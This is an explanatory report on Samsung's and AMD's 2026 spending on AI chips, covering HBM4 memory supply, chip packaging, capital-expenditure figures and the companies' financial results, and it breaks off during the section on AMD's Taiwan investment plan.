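# Samsung's and AMD's 2026 investments and the challenge to Nvidia in AI chips

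## How AI chips are made and who supplies whom

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence models, mainly multiplying very large grids of numbers. Data centers use accelerators for training, which sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Its accelerators developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry still calls them GPUs.

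Samsung Electronics, the South Korean electronics group, and AMD, an American chip designer, both sharply raised their spending on AI chips in 2026. Their programmes are separate and very different in size and kind, although press coverage treated them as a single challenge to Nvidia after AMD's second-quarter results and Samsung's half-year report came out in August. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, while Samsung sells components and manufacturing to both Nvidia and its rivals.

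### From design to rack

AMD's 2026 plans depend on an accelerator called the MI455X. AMD designed it but owns no chip factories, or "fabs", which makes AMD a fabless company. Nvidia is also fabless, as is Broadcom, another American firm. Broadcom designs custom accelerators for Google, Meta and others that want an alternative to Nvidia's standard products, as The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* explains. The industry calls the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, hyperscalers.

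A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes AMD's MI455X by printing circuits onto silicon wafers and cutting the wafers into small rectangles called dies. According to AMD's white paper on the chip, it has 320 billion transistors on twelve dies. Eight of the dies do the calculations, and TSMC makes them on its most advanced process, 2-nanometer. The other four hold cache memory and connections and are made on the older 3-nanometer process. Designers split a processor into several dies partly to protect yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because a flaw in the silicon then ruins one small die instead of the whole processor.

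Ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough for such a chip, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. This is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor and exchanges data with it over a very wide connection. The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM4, the generation entering use in 2026. Each stack has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as in the previous generation. Together the twelve stacks hold 432 gigabytes and deliver up to 23.3 terabytes a second. Inference depends heavily on this speed, because a model that uses all its parameters for every word fragment has to read them all from memory each time. The MI455X can read its full 432 gigabytes about 54 times a second, so a model of this kind that filled the memory could give a single user at most about 54 word fragments a second, however fast the chip did the arithmetic.

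SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. In March, TechSpot reported estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that gave SK hynix about 57% of the market and Samsung about 22%. But Samsung (2026) announced that month that it and AMD would "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X, which puts Samsung ahead of SK hynix for that chip. SK hynix also supports AMD's HBM4 supply, according to remarks by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, in 金融界's *AMD苏姿丰在首尔称三星SK海力士至关重要 拟投资数百亿美元* (2026). Samsung rates its HBM4 at up to 3.3 terabytes a second per stack, but AMD's figures for the MI455X work out at about 1.9, so AMD is running the memory well below the speed that Samsung advertises.

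Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory in a single unit with very dense connections. In the assembly Tom's Hardware describes, four compute dies sit on top of each of two cache dies. TSMC's CoWoS-L technology connects the cache dies to each other and to two input-output dies, and connects each cache die to six HBM stacks. StorageReview notes that this is the largest chip anyone has built with CoWoS-L. A bad joint at this stage is expensive because it can waste a dozen good dies and a dozen stacks of scarce memory.

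TSMC therefore both makes the MI455X's dies and supplies the technology that joins them to the memory. In May, AMD (2026) announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan and named the packaging companies ASE, SPIL and PTI. The packaging work it described with them was for Venice, its new server CPU (the general-purpose processor that runs alongside accelerators), not the MI455X.

Large customers now want rack-scale systems rather than loose chips. AMD's version, Helios, is a cabinet of accelerators, processors and networking that the company designs and sells as a single computer. Each of its eighteen trays holds four MI455X accelerators and one CPU. Twelve network switches sit between the trays, each connected directly to all 72 accelerators, so the accelerators can share 31 terabytes of memory. A Helios rack uses 864 stacks of HBM4. SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data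 center revenue, but its stock falls* (2026) reports AMD's claim that this is 50% more HBM than competing products use. Contract manufacturers including Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec help build the racks, and AMD lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle among the customers.

Helios is AMD's first rack-scale system, and Nvidia was already selling complete rack-scale systems before it. Developers program Helios through ROCm, AMD's software for its accelerators, while Nvidia's customers use CUDA.

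### Samsung's customers and Samsung's competitors

Samsung supplies memory and manufacturing in this chain, and Nvidia buys the memory. Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 and had supplied Nvidia by mid-March, according to *AMD will use Samsung's HBM4 chips in its next-generation AI GPUs* (Shaik, 2026). The memory is for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform against which AMD is pitching Helios (HotHardware, *AMD Taps Samsung As Primary HBM4 Partner For Instinct MI455X AI GPUs*). The brokerage KB Securities expects Nvidia to take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2027, with the rest going to Google, Amazon, AMD and other customers (Nam, 2026, *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*).

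Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed a separate foundry partnership with Samsung in the same week of March that Samsung signed with AMD, TechSpot reported. In June he met the head of Samsung's chip division in Seoul, with next-generation chips on the agenda, according to *Next-gen chips discussed at top NVIDIA and Samsung meeting in Korea* (Farooqui, 2026).

Samsung's nearest competitor in HBM is SK hynix, which overtook it by becoming Nvidia's main supplier. JPMorgan projected that SK hynix would provide 54% of the HBM that Nvidia buys in 2026, Nam writes. Samsung trails its foundry competitor, TSMC, by much more. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts TSMC's foundry revenue at about eleven times Samsung's, and Samsung's reported yield on its 2-nanometer process near 55%. At that yield, a wafer with 100 dies would give 55 good chips. A foundry with an 80%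 yield would get 80, so Samsung's cost per good chip would be about 45% higher if wafers cost the same.

Samsung's memory business helps its foundry in two ways. It earns record profits, which have let the company support the foundry for years. It also creates foundry work, because every HBM4 memory stack sits on a logic die, a small processor that manages the data moving in and out. Tom's Hardware found that orders for these dies helped move the foundry back toward profit. Samsung's foundry can therefore gain work from an accelerator even when TSMC makes the main dies.

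Samsung also backs Nvidia's challengers. In September it took a stake in a company that hopes to rival Nvidia's AI chips (Farooqui, 2026). In July it signed a memorandum with Broadcom, worth a very large sum, that covers foundry work and HBM for Broadcom's accelerators. According to Euronext, the foundry work includes chips for high-speed communications, so not all of the sum is for accelerators.

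AMD is the world's largest supplier of GPUs after Nvidia, and the two compete for both customers and suppliers. Both depend on TSMC for manufacturing and on the Korean memory makers for HBM. Samsung's foundry might one day give AMD a second source. However, the March memorandum commits AMD and Samsung only to "discuss opportunities" for foundry work, and Su gave no details of any contract when reporters asked her in October, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*. They cite an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities who thinks AMD could start using Samsung's 2-nanometer process in the first half of 2028 for gaming GPUs and for laptop and server CPUs, but not for AI accelerators.

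### What companies mean by "investment"

News reports use "investment" for several kinds of spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, pays for buildings and equipment. It is high at companies that own factories, like Samsung, and normally low at fabless companies, which is why AMD's $808 million in the second quarter attracted notice. Research and development spending pays mainly for engineers and prototypes. Companies generally charge it against profit at once, whereas they spread the cost of a machine over the years they use it. A rise in AMD's research spending can therefore lead to a better accelerator without increasing capex.

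A purchase commitment is a promise to buy future supply. It can bind a company for years without appearing in its capital expenditure or debts. AMD's second-quarter balance sheet lists "Commitments and contingencies (See Note 10)" with no amount beside it, but the data site OpenCapital put AMD's unrecorded purchase commitments at $25.66 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Companies also buy shares in other firms, as Samsung did in September, or acquire whole firms. AMD, for example, has agreed to buy World Labs, a start-up that develops AI models of three-dimensional space, for about $8.2 billion. A supplier can also offer its own shares to a customer. When Meta agreed in February to buy up to $60 billion of AMD's AI chips over five years, it received an option to buy as much as 10% of AMD.

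Samsung and Broadcom have signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is usually not a binding order. StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* reports that the companies "expect" their collaboration to exceed $200 billion through 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung had won "a contract worth more than $200 billion". The difference matters to anyone adding up commitments, because Broadcom can order far less than $200 billion without breaking a contract.

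Some announcements can't be placed in these categories because the company doesn't say what the money is for. AMD, for example, gave no breakdown of its $10 billion for Taiwan, so the total could include equipment, advance payments, ordinary purchases or all three.

The form of a deal matters a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Alder, a chip designer, wants to buy $900 million of memory from Birch over three years, and Birch needs $300 million of new machines to make it.

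- Capex: Alder buys the machines itself, places them in Birch's factory and reports $300 million of capex.
- Prepayment: Alder pays Birch $300 million in advance. Birch buys the machines and reports the capex. Alder's balance sheet shows a prepayment, which shrinks as the memory arrives.
- Footnote: Alder pays nothing yet but signs a binding promise to buy all $900 million. Birch borrows the money for the machines, and the deal appears in Alder's accounts only in a note on commitments.

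Alder gets the same memory each time, but its reported capex is either $300 million or zero. Adding a customer's commitments to its supplier's capex can also count the same money twice. This is a risk with AMD and Samsung, because AMD's memory purchases help fund Samsung's factories.

### The 2026 announcements by date

Only two of the events below fell in August, and both were regular financial reports.

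- February: AMD agrees to sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years.
- February: Samsung begins mass production of HBM4.
- 18 March: Samsung and AMD sign their memorandum on HBM4 for the MI455X.
- 19 March: Samsung publishes its investment plan.
- 21 May: AMD announces more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan.
- June: South Korea unveils an $880 billion domestic plan under which Samsung and SK hynix will build four chip plants, according to The Next Web.
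- 24 June: SK hynix files for a Nasdaq listing worth about $29 billion, as TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* (2026) records.
- July: AMD launches the MI455X and Helios.
- 24 July: Samsung and Broadcom announce their memorandum, with an expected value above $200 billion.
- 30 July: Samsung reports its second-quarter results.
- 4 August: AMD (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion.
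- August: Samsung publishes its half-year report.
- 15 September: News appears of Samsung's stake in a would-be rival to Nvidia.
- By 7 October: AMD agrees to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion.
- 7 October: Su, on a tour of Taiwan and South Korea, speaks of investing "tens of billions", according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026).
- 3 November: AMD reports record data-center revenue of $8.5 billion for the third quarter, as told by Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

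## What Samsung committed to spend

Samsung filed its 2026 investment plan on 19 March, the day after it signed the HBM4 memorandum with AMD. It plans to spend more than 110 trillion won on facilities and research during the year "to secure leadership in the AI semiconductor era" (Samsung Electronics, 2026). The filing does not divide the total between facilities and research, or between chips and Samsung's phones, televisions and displays. Samsung adds that the plan may change with market conditions. The plan is a statement of intent to shareholders that no customer or government can enforce.

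### How the 110 trillion won adds up

Kim and Jin (2026), in *Samsung Electronics plans over $73 billion investment*, convert the 110 trillion won at that day's exchange rate of about 1,502 won to the dollar. In 2025, Samsung spent 52.7 trillion won on facilities, of which 47.5 trillion went to Device Solutions, its chip division, according to Samsung Electronics' *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). Invezz's *Samsung is spending $73B on chips in 2026* puts 2025 research spending at 37.74 trillion won. The 110 trillion won is 21.6% more than the combined 2025 total of 90.4 trillion. Financial News (2026) notes that Samsung had never before invested over 100 trillion won in a year.

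Samsung's total includes research, so it is not directly comparable to other companies' capital expenditure. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) still compared it with the roughly $50 billion that TSMC had planned for capital expenditure, and found Samsung's outlay larger. If Samsung split the 110 trillion won as it split its 2025 spending, 58%, or about $43 billion, would go to facilities, including about $38 billion for chip facilities. Both amounts are below TSMC's figure, and Samsung has to fund memory as well as foundry.

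Bloomberg also treated the whole sum as spending on chips, but The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Invest Over 110 Trillion Won This Year* says only that most of it should go to the chip division. Acquisitions would be in addition to this sum. Samsung wants to buy companies in robotics, medical technology, car electronics and air conditioning, and could pay for them from its cash reserves, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung to spend record $73 billion on facilities, R&D* notes.

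In its filing, Samsung said it aims to lead in expensive memory such as HBM and to offer a "one-stop solution" in which customers buy memory, foundry work and advanced packaging from the same company. The filing names no competitor as a target and does not mention Nvidia, so the plan itself gives no basis for the idea that Samsung is challenging Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that Samsung was trying to retake the HBM lead from SK hynix. Invezz identified SK hynix, TSMC and Intel's foundry business, all manufacturers, as the companies that should worry, and mentioned Nvidia as a customer.

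### Spending through September

The half-year report in August, the first good check on the plan, showed that Samsung was on course. Samsung invested 25.6 trillion won in chip facilities from January to June, 23.5% more than a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix 1H26 Chip Facility Investment Up 35%* (2026). Company-wide research spending rose by 51.5% to 27.4 trillion won, a record for six months. Together these come to 53 trillion won, or 48% of the plan, before counting facilities outside the chip division, which cost 5.2 trillion won in all of 2025.

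Samsung was on course mainly because of research spending. If the second half had matched the first, research spending would have risen 45% for the year and spending on chip facilities only 8%. It is unclear how much of the research concerned chips, since Samsung did not publish a figure for the division. Kyal (2026) calculated that second-quarter capital expenditure, at 14.1 trillion won, was 31.5% below financial analysts' average forecast, although revenue and profit beat expectations.

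SK hynix raised its spending faster than Samsung. TrendForce reports that its facility investment rose 56.4% to 17.6 trillion won in the same six months, and its research spending nearly doubled to 6 trillion won. Samsung still spent more, but its 25.6 trillion won also had to cover its foundry, while SK hynix is a memory company. Samsung's facility spending in the first half of the year therefore gave little sign of a push to overtake SK hynix in HBM.

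Samsung had invested 52.8 trillion won in chip facilities by the end of September, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Subtracting the half-year figure leaves about 27.1 trillion won for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months. Cash payments also rose, from 14.1 trillion won in the second quarter to 26.9 trillion in the third, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *三星电子Q3营收再创新高*.

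On 29 October, Samsung published a plan to spend 84.4 trillion won on facilities in 2026, 60% more than in 2025. The plan includes 76.8 trillion won for chips and 3.9 trillion for displays, and Samsung again reserved the right to change the figures, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 올해 시설투자 84.4조원…91% 반도체 투입*.

| Trillion won | Facilities, whole company | Of which chips | Research, whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
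| 2025, actual | 52.7 | 47.5 | 37.7 |
| January–June 2026 | – | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| January–September 2026 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 41.8 |
| 2026, plan of 29 October | 84.4 | 76.8 | – |

Samsung's March figure of 110 trillion won included research, while its October plan covers only facilities. The March figure is still out of date, because the planned facilities and the research Samsung had already paid for by September add up to 126 trillion won. If Samsung spends as much on research in the fourth quarter as it did in the third (14.4 trillion), its total for 2026 will be about 141 trillion won, 28% above the March figure and 56% above 2025.

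To get there, Samsung has to spend about 24 trillion won on chip facilities between October and December, slightly less than in the previous quarter. That looks feasible. Its October plans are not especially reliable, but the last one was too low. With two months of the year left, Samsung Electronics' *Announcement of Capex Plan for FY 2025* (2025) projected spending of 47.4 trillion won for the year, and the company spent 52.7 trillion.

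The new plan also lifts Samsung's capex on chips alone above the roughly $50 billion that TSMC was planning in March. Samsung's 76.8 trillion won is about $57 billion at the late-October exchange rate. Part of the gap is due to currency movements, since the same sum would be $51 billion at the March rate.

### The profits behind the plan

Samsung can afford this because of its memory business. On 30 July, Samsung Electronics (2026) reported record second-quarter revenue of 171.5 trillion won and a record operating profit of 89.5 trillion won. Kim (2026), in *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit*, writes that nearly all of the profit came from chips, thanks to higher prices and larger shipments of HBM. The quarter's operating profit was more than twice the 43.6 trillion won Samsung made in all of 2025. It also exceeded the profit of about $53.5 billion that Nvidia made in its most recent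 quarter (Money Today, 2026).

Research spending has already been deducted from that profit, so the profit mainly has to cover factories. The second quarter's profit alone exceeds the 84.4 trillion won that Samsung now plans to spend on facilities in the whole year. Operations generated 105.1 trillion won in cash during the quarter, and Samsung spent 14.1 trillion on facilities, leaving 91 trillion. Operating profit rose to 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter, of which chips earned 106.5 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

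At the end of September, Samsung held 197.6 trillion won more in cash than it owed, up 30 trillion from three months earlier despite the jump in construction spending. It expects to return between 90 and 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, according to 鲍, which is probably more than it will spend on factories and equipment. A shortage of funds is therefore not limiting its expansion. But its profits depend on high memory prices, which could fall before the largest of the new factories open.

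### Memory lines, Pyeongtaek and Taylor

Samsung has not published an itemized list of its projects and their costs. In October it gave only a broad breakdown, with memory spending going to new fabs and other infrastructure and foundry spending going mostly to Taylor, Texas (서, 2026, *삼성전자 올해 시설투자 84.4조원…이재용, 기술 초격차 박차*). Earlier reports on individual sites provide some of the missing details.

The memory dies in HBM are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. For HBM4, Samsung makes them on a process called 1c, the sixth generation of its 10-nanometer class. A newer process makes smaller memory cells, so each wafer holds more data, but it needs new equipment, including machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Invezz reports that Samsung is buying more of these machines.

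Samsung can make more HBM4 by converting lines that make older memory or by fitting out new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Converting a line is relatively quick because the building already exists, but Samsung loses that line's old output. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed Korean reports that Samsung would do both, converting existing lines and expanding a new one called P4, and that major work could begin in January.

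Clean rooms were scarce from the start. A month earlier, TrendForce (2025) had forecast that Samsung would spend $20 billion on DRAM in 2026, up 11%, to advance HBM production on the 1c process and add a little capacity at P4. It expected only Samsung and SK hynix to be able to expand their lines, and only slightly. Samsung's budget has since grown far beyond what that forecast implied, but new clean rooms take years to build, so much of the extra money can't increase memory output right away.

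In the summer, Samsung's managers expected HBM4 sales to triple from the second quarter to the third, according to Kyal. That increase must have come from lines Samsung had already built or converted, since no factory begun in 2026 could have been ready.

P4 is part of Samsung's largest production base, at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Tom's Hardware describes five lines there, P1 to P5. Samsung has brought forward equipment deliveries to P4, where it is reportedly installing capacity for HBM4. It had stopped building P5, the last fab planned for the site, but resumed when demand for AI memory rose. In November 2025 the company scheduled P5 to begin operating in 2028 (The Korea Times, *Samsung to invest 450 tril. won over next 5 years*, 2025). Spending on P5 in 2026 therefore won't increase the supply of HBM4 for the accelerators now on sale.

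Taylor is a foundry project and has had more setbacks. Tom's Hardware puts the reported cost of the full campus (two fabs, a packaging plant and a research center) at around $44 billion. Construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025, reportedly because Samsung lacked committed customers and had poor yields on the process planned for the site. The US government cut its maximum grant from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion as Samsung reduced the project's scope.

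Samsung began moving equipment into its first Taylor fab in April 2026. It aims to start trial production by the end of the year and mass production in 2027. It plans to use a version of its 2-nanometer process and eventually reach a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month. The main customer is Tesla, whose chip is reportedly about six months behind schedule, so the fab may not ship large volumes until late 2027.

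Samsung also plans to build a second fab. Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory division, said in July that the company would start construction before the end of 2026 and hoped to begin production by 2030, according to Kim's report on the second-quarter results. AMD and Nvidia will have replaced the accelerators they launched in 2026 well before then.

### The long-term plan announced in June

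On 25 June, several outlets reported that Samsung would pledge a much larger sum, 1,000 trillion won (about $650 billion) over ten years, according to The Next Web's *Samsung’s $647bn home investment heads for the chip-starved southwest*. Fortune (2026) traces the figure to a South Korean newspaper, Maeil Business Newspaper. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Samsung to Unveil Record $650 Bn South Korea Investment amid AI Boom* lists the package's reported contents: about 300 trillion won for a chip complex in the southwest, some 60 trillion for plants at Yongin near Seoul, and more than 350 trillion for AI infrastructure, including data centers.

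Samsung's own statement came four days later and differed in size, period and content. Samsung Electronics' *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) sets out a "domestic investment vision" of about 2,450 trillion won, or nearly $1.6 trillion at that day's exchange rate, over the fifteen years from 2026 through 2040. The annual average of 163 trillion won is itself larger than the reported package of 100 trillion.

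About 2,100 trillion won of the total is for chips. Samsung assigns 1,650 trillion to Yongin and its existing chip sites and 400 trillion to Gwangju, a city in the southwest. Reuters reports another 56 trillion for HBM fabs in Cheonan and Onyang, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining chip budget. The money outside chips goes to displays, consumer devices and other businesses, including a production line for humanoid robots. The plan covers only South Korea, so it excludes Taylor. It also doesn't include the large sum for data centers that newspapers had expected from Samsung. In the government's plan, SK, GS and Naver make that investment.

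Samsung presented its plan at a government event, and several of the figures announced there overlap. The official account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), puts President Lee Jae Myung's three "mega-projects" at 1,558 trillion won, including 800 trillion for four memory fabs in Honam, the region around Gwangju. Samsung and SK hynix are each to provide half of that 800 trillion, which is the $518 billion reported in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Associated Press, 2026). The government's 800 trillion therefore already includes Samsung's 400 trillion for Gwangju.

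Financial News (2026) reports a still higher figure, 2,655 trillion won, for Samsung Group, the family of companies that includes Samsung Electronics. The group's total includes businesses that have little to do with accelerators. For instance, a 140 trillion won programme for the central Chungcheong region covers displays and batteries as well as memory and packaging materials (The Next Web, *Samsung details $90bn plan for South Korea’s Chungcheong region*, 2026).

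None of this binds Samsung, which calls the plan "a guideline for reference" and gives no date for a board decision. In June, the company had not yet chosen a location for the new fabs. Reuters reported that Samsung was considering Gwangju because it expected government help with electricity, water, workers and living conditions.

Not all of the 2,450 trillion won was new, because Samsung counted work already under way at Pyeongtaek and the existing project at Yongin. In January 2024, the city of Yongin announced that Samsung would build six fabs there instead of five and raise its investment from 300 to 360 trillion won, as The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Advanced System Semiconductor Industrial Complex Investment Expanded* reports. Another 120 trillion won was to pay for three fabs at Pyeongtaek, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Where Will Samsung's 500 Trillion and SK's 122 Trillion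 Complex Investments Be*. In November 2025, Samsung Group promised 450 trillion won over five years, and the new plan covers almost all of that period.

Roughly 400 trillion to 1,600 trillion won of the chip spending is new. The low figure is for Gwangju, the clearest addition because it would be a new production site. The high figure is what remains of the 2,100 trillion after subtracting the 480 trillion pledged for Yongin and Pyeongtaek in 2024. It surely overstates the new spending, because it includes upgrades to existing factories that Samsung would have had to pay for anyway. At the 2025 rate of 47.5 trillion won a year, routine chip investment would come to over 700 trillion by 2040.

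Some of the increase may also reflect a higher cost per factory. The 2024 pledge worked out to 60 trillion won for each Yongin fab, while the two Gwangju fabs would cost 200 trillion won each. Samsung hasn't explained the difference, which could come from bigger buildings, more expensive machines or a longer period of equipment purchases.

The purpose of the Yongin investment has also shifted. The 2024 plan reserved Yongin for a "system semiconductor" cluster, meaning processors and other logic chips, and its first fab was to serve Samsung's foundry from 2030. By June 2026, Samsung was citing growing demand for memory to justify its investment in Yongin and the other existing clusters, Financial News reports.

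The whole plan would require an average of 140 trillion won a year for chips in South Korea alone. In 2026, its record year, Samsung intends to spend 76.8 trillion won on chip facilities, including those in Texas.

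## What AMD committed to spend

AMD spends far less than Samsung on buildings and equipment, but its capital expenditure surprised analysts in August. It was $808 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $282 million a year earlier and the roughly $300 million that analysts had expected. Most of AMD's 2026 commitments to AI chips were in research, supply contracts and shares, which that figure excludes.

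### The results of 4 August

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, up 50% from a year earlier. Data-center revenue rose 107% to $6.7 billion, accounting for $3.5 billion of the $3.9 billion total increase. AMD made an operating profit of $2.0 billion, compared with a loss of $134 million in the same quarter of 2025. The 2025 result included an $800 million charge for MI308 accelerators that US export controls had stopped AMD from selling to China, which exaggerates the improvement.

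AMD's data-center revenue includes sales of its EPYC server CPUs as well as its Instinct AI accelerators. In its *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), AMD said that EPYC sales had grown by more than 70% and Instinct sales had more than doubled. It doesn't publish a separate revenue figure for either.

Capex grew much faster than sales, rising from 3.7% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.0% in the second quarter of 2026. AMD spent $494 million in the first half of 2025 and $258 million in the third quarter, according to investingLive's *AMD tops estimates with strong Q3 revenue and profit guidance* (2025). It spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in those nine months combined.

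The August filing describes the $808 million only as "purchases of property and equipment". For a fabless company, that could mean computers for its engineers, laboratory and test equipment, or machines it owns but places in a supplier's factory. Machines at a packaging company would add fairly directly to the supply of accelerators, while computers for engineers would mainly help with future designs.

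The value of AMD's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose by $1,127 million in the first half of the year. Cash spending of $1,197 million minus $427 million of depreciation and amortization would account for only $770 million of that increase. Some of the remaining $357 million could be equipment that AMD had received but not yet paid for. If so, paying for it would add to capex in later quarters.

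It is unclear whether $808 million is AMD's highest quarterly capex ever. In the filing, AMD described its revenue and adjusted operating profit as records, but not its capex. AMD also owned chip factories until 2009 and may have spent more in a quarter then, so comparing the figure with recent years isn't enough to show that it is a record.

AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, gave analysts a third-quarter forecast for revenue (about $13 billion), gross margin and operating expenses (about $3.65 billion, excluding share awards and some other items). Her prepared forecast did not include capital spending, so investors could not tell from it whether the second-quarter jump in that spending would last.

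### Spending that capex leaves out

To sell more accelerators, AMD has to design the chips, reserve its suppliers' capacity and pay for the parts, and little of this counts as capex. AMD spent $2.5 billion on research in the second quarter, three times its capex and 33% more than a year earlier. Hu said the increase in operating expenses was going into AI chips, complete systems and software.

The table shows AMD's main kinds of spending and commitments. The figures come from the August filing, except the one for purchase commitments, which is OpenCapital's figure for the first quarter.

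| $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, first half | 494 | 1,197 |
| Research and development, first half | 3,622 | 4,925 |
| Purchases of long-term investments, first half | 358 | 844 |
| Inventory, end of December and end of June | 7,920 | 8,468 |
| Prepaid expenses and other current assets, same dates | 2,160 | 2,662 |
| Unpaid bills to suppliers, same dates | 2,929 | 5,359 |
| Long-term operating lease liabilities, same dates | 625 | 1,050 |
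| Purchase commitments outside the balance sheet, first quarter | – | 25,660 |

The rows can't be added together because capex and research are sums spent over six months, inventory is a stock of goods on one day, and purchase commitments are future bills. When a supplier delivers chips under a commitment, their cost is no longer counted in purchase commitments but in inventory, and also in unpaid bills until AMD pays.

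The purchase commitments are by far the largest item. They equal about five times AMD's second-quarter cost of sales, which was $5.1 billion excluding amortization from past acquisitions. At that quarter's rate, AMD had promised to buy more than a year's worth of supply. The commitments are about twice the $13.1 billion AMD had in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. AMD can pay for them only if customers keep buying its products or lenders and shareholders provide the money.

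When the export controls took effect, AMD had MI308 chips and components on hand that it could no longer sell as planned, which led to the $800 million charge. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it reversed about $360 million of that charge and sold about $390 million of MI308 accelerators to China. AMD's commitments are now so large that a similar loss of demand could cost it much more.

Prepayments are harder to measure. AMD's cash flow statement shows that prepaid expenses and other assets used $991 million of cash in the first half of 2026, up from $377 million a year earlier. The current portion, which AMD expects to use within a year, rose by only $502 million. The other $489 million or so probably went into longer-term assets, which would include any advance to a supplier for several years of deliveries. But the filing doesn't separate payments to suppliers from other items, so $991 million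 is at best an upper limit on what AMD advanced to suppliers in those six months.

Leases are another way to obtain facilities without capex. AMD's long-term obligations under operating leases rose by 68% in six months, to $1.05 billion. AMD doesn't say in the filing what it is renting.

AMD's cash flow in the second quarter also benefited from bills it had yet to pay. Its operations generated $2.37 billion, but the amount it owed suppliers rose by $2.27 billion. A $1.25 billion rise in the amount customers owed AMD partly offset that benefit. After capex, AMD had $1.56 billion of free cash flow, down from $2.57 billion in the first quarter. Higher capex explains about two-fifths of the fall, and lower operating cash flow the rest.

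### The results of 3 November

AMD's third-quarter revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.377 billion, and its data-center revenue rose 97% to $8.546 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). In August, the company had forecast at most $13.3 billion. Data-center revenue grew by about $4.2 billion, slightly more than total revenue did, because sales of gaming products fell 40%.

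CPUs led this growth. Su told analysts that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, Kovar reports. The whole data-center segment grew by 97%, so the rest of it, mainly accelerators, must have grown a little more slowly. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report and transcript of the November call, adds that AMD expects AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. AI therefore brought in less than half of the segment's record third-quarter revenue, or under $4.3 billion, and the rest came from products that don't compete with Nvidia's accelerators.

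AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, as it delivers more Helios racks and more of its new Venice CPUs. 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) reports that AMD also expects adjusted operating expenses to rise to about $3.75 billion, with an adjusted gross margin of about 55%, compared with 56% in the third quarter. Hu told analysts in August that the margin on AI products was slightly below the company's average, so a larger share of sales from accelerators would tend to lower the overall margin.

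AMD's inventory grew by about $3 billion in one quarter, from $8.5 billion at the end of June to $11.5 billion at the end of September, after growing by only $0.5 billion in the previous six months. AMD was stocking up for its data-center business, and 东方财富网 expects capital spending and further stocking to keep using up cash. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems*, also describes AMD turning a smaller share of its profit into cash.

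AMD's inventory has grown roughly in line with expected sales, so the increase doesn't suggest that the company is failing to sell its products. At a 55% margin, the $17 billion of revenue forecast for the fourth quarter would mean about $7.7 billion of costs. The September inventory is about 1.5 times that amount, while the June inventory was about 1.4 times the third quarter's costs. But AMD buys parts months before it delivers a rack, so a late product or a delayed data center would leave it holding expensive components.

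AMD also raised its forecast for 2027. In August it expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% and total data-center revenue to more than double. By November it expected server CPU revenue to double and AI revenue to grow even faster. According to 东方财富网, the company now forecasts total revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, with data centers providing more than 80% of revenue.

### The Taiwan plan and Su's "tens of billions"

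AMD has made two broad announcements about spending on its suppliers. On 21 May it announced a plan to spend more than $10 billion in Taiwan, and on 7 October Su spoke in Seoul of investing tens of billions across the supply chain.

AMD's capex was $808 million in the second quarter. At that rate, AMD would need just over three years to spend the $10 billion, even if all its capex went to Taiwan. The plan must therefore run for several years, include other kinds of spending, or both.

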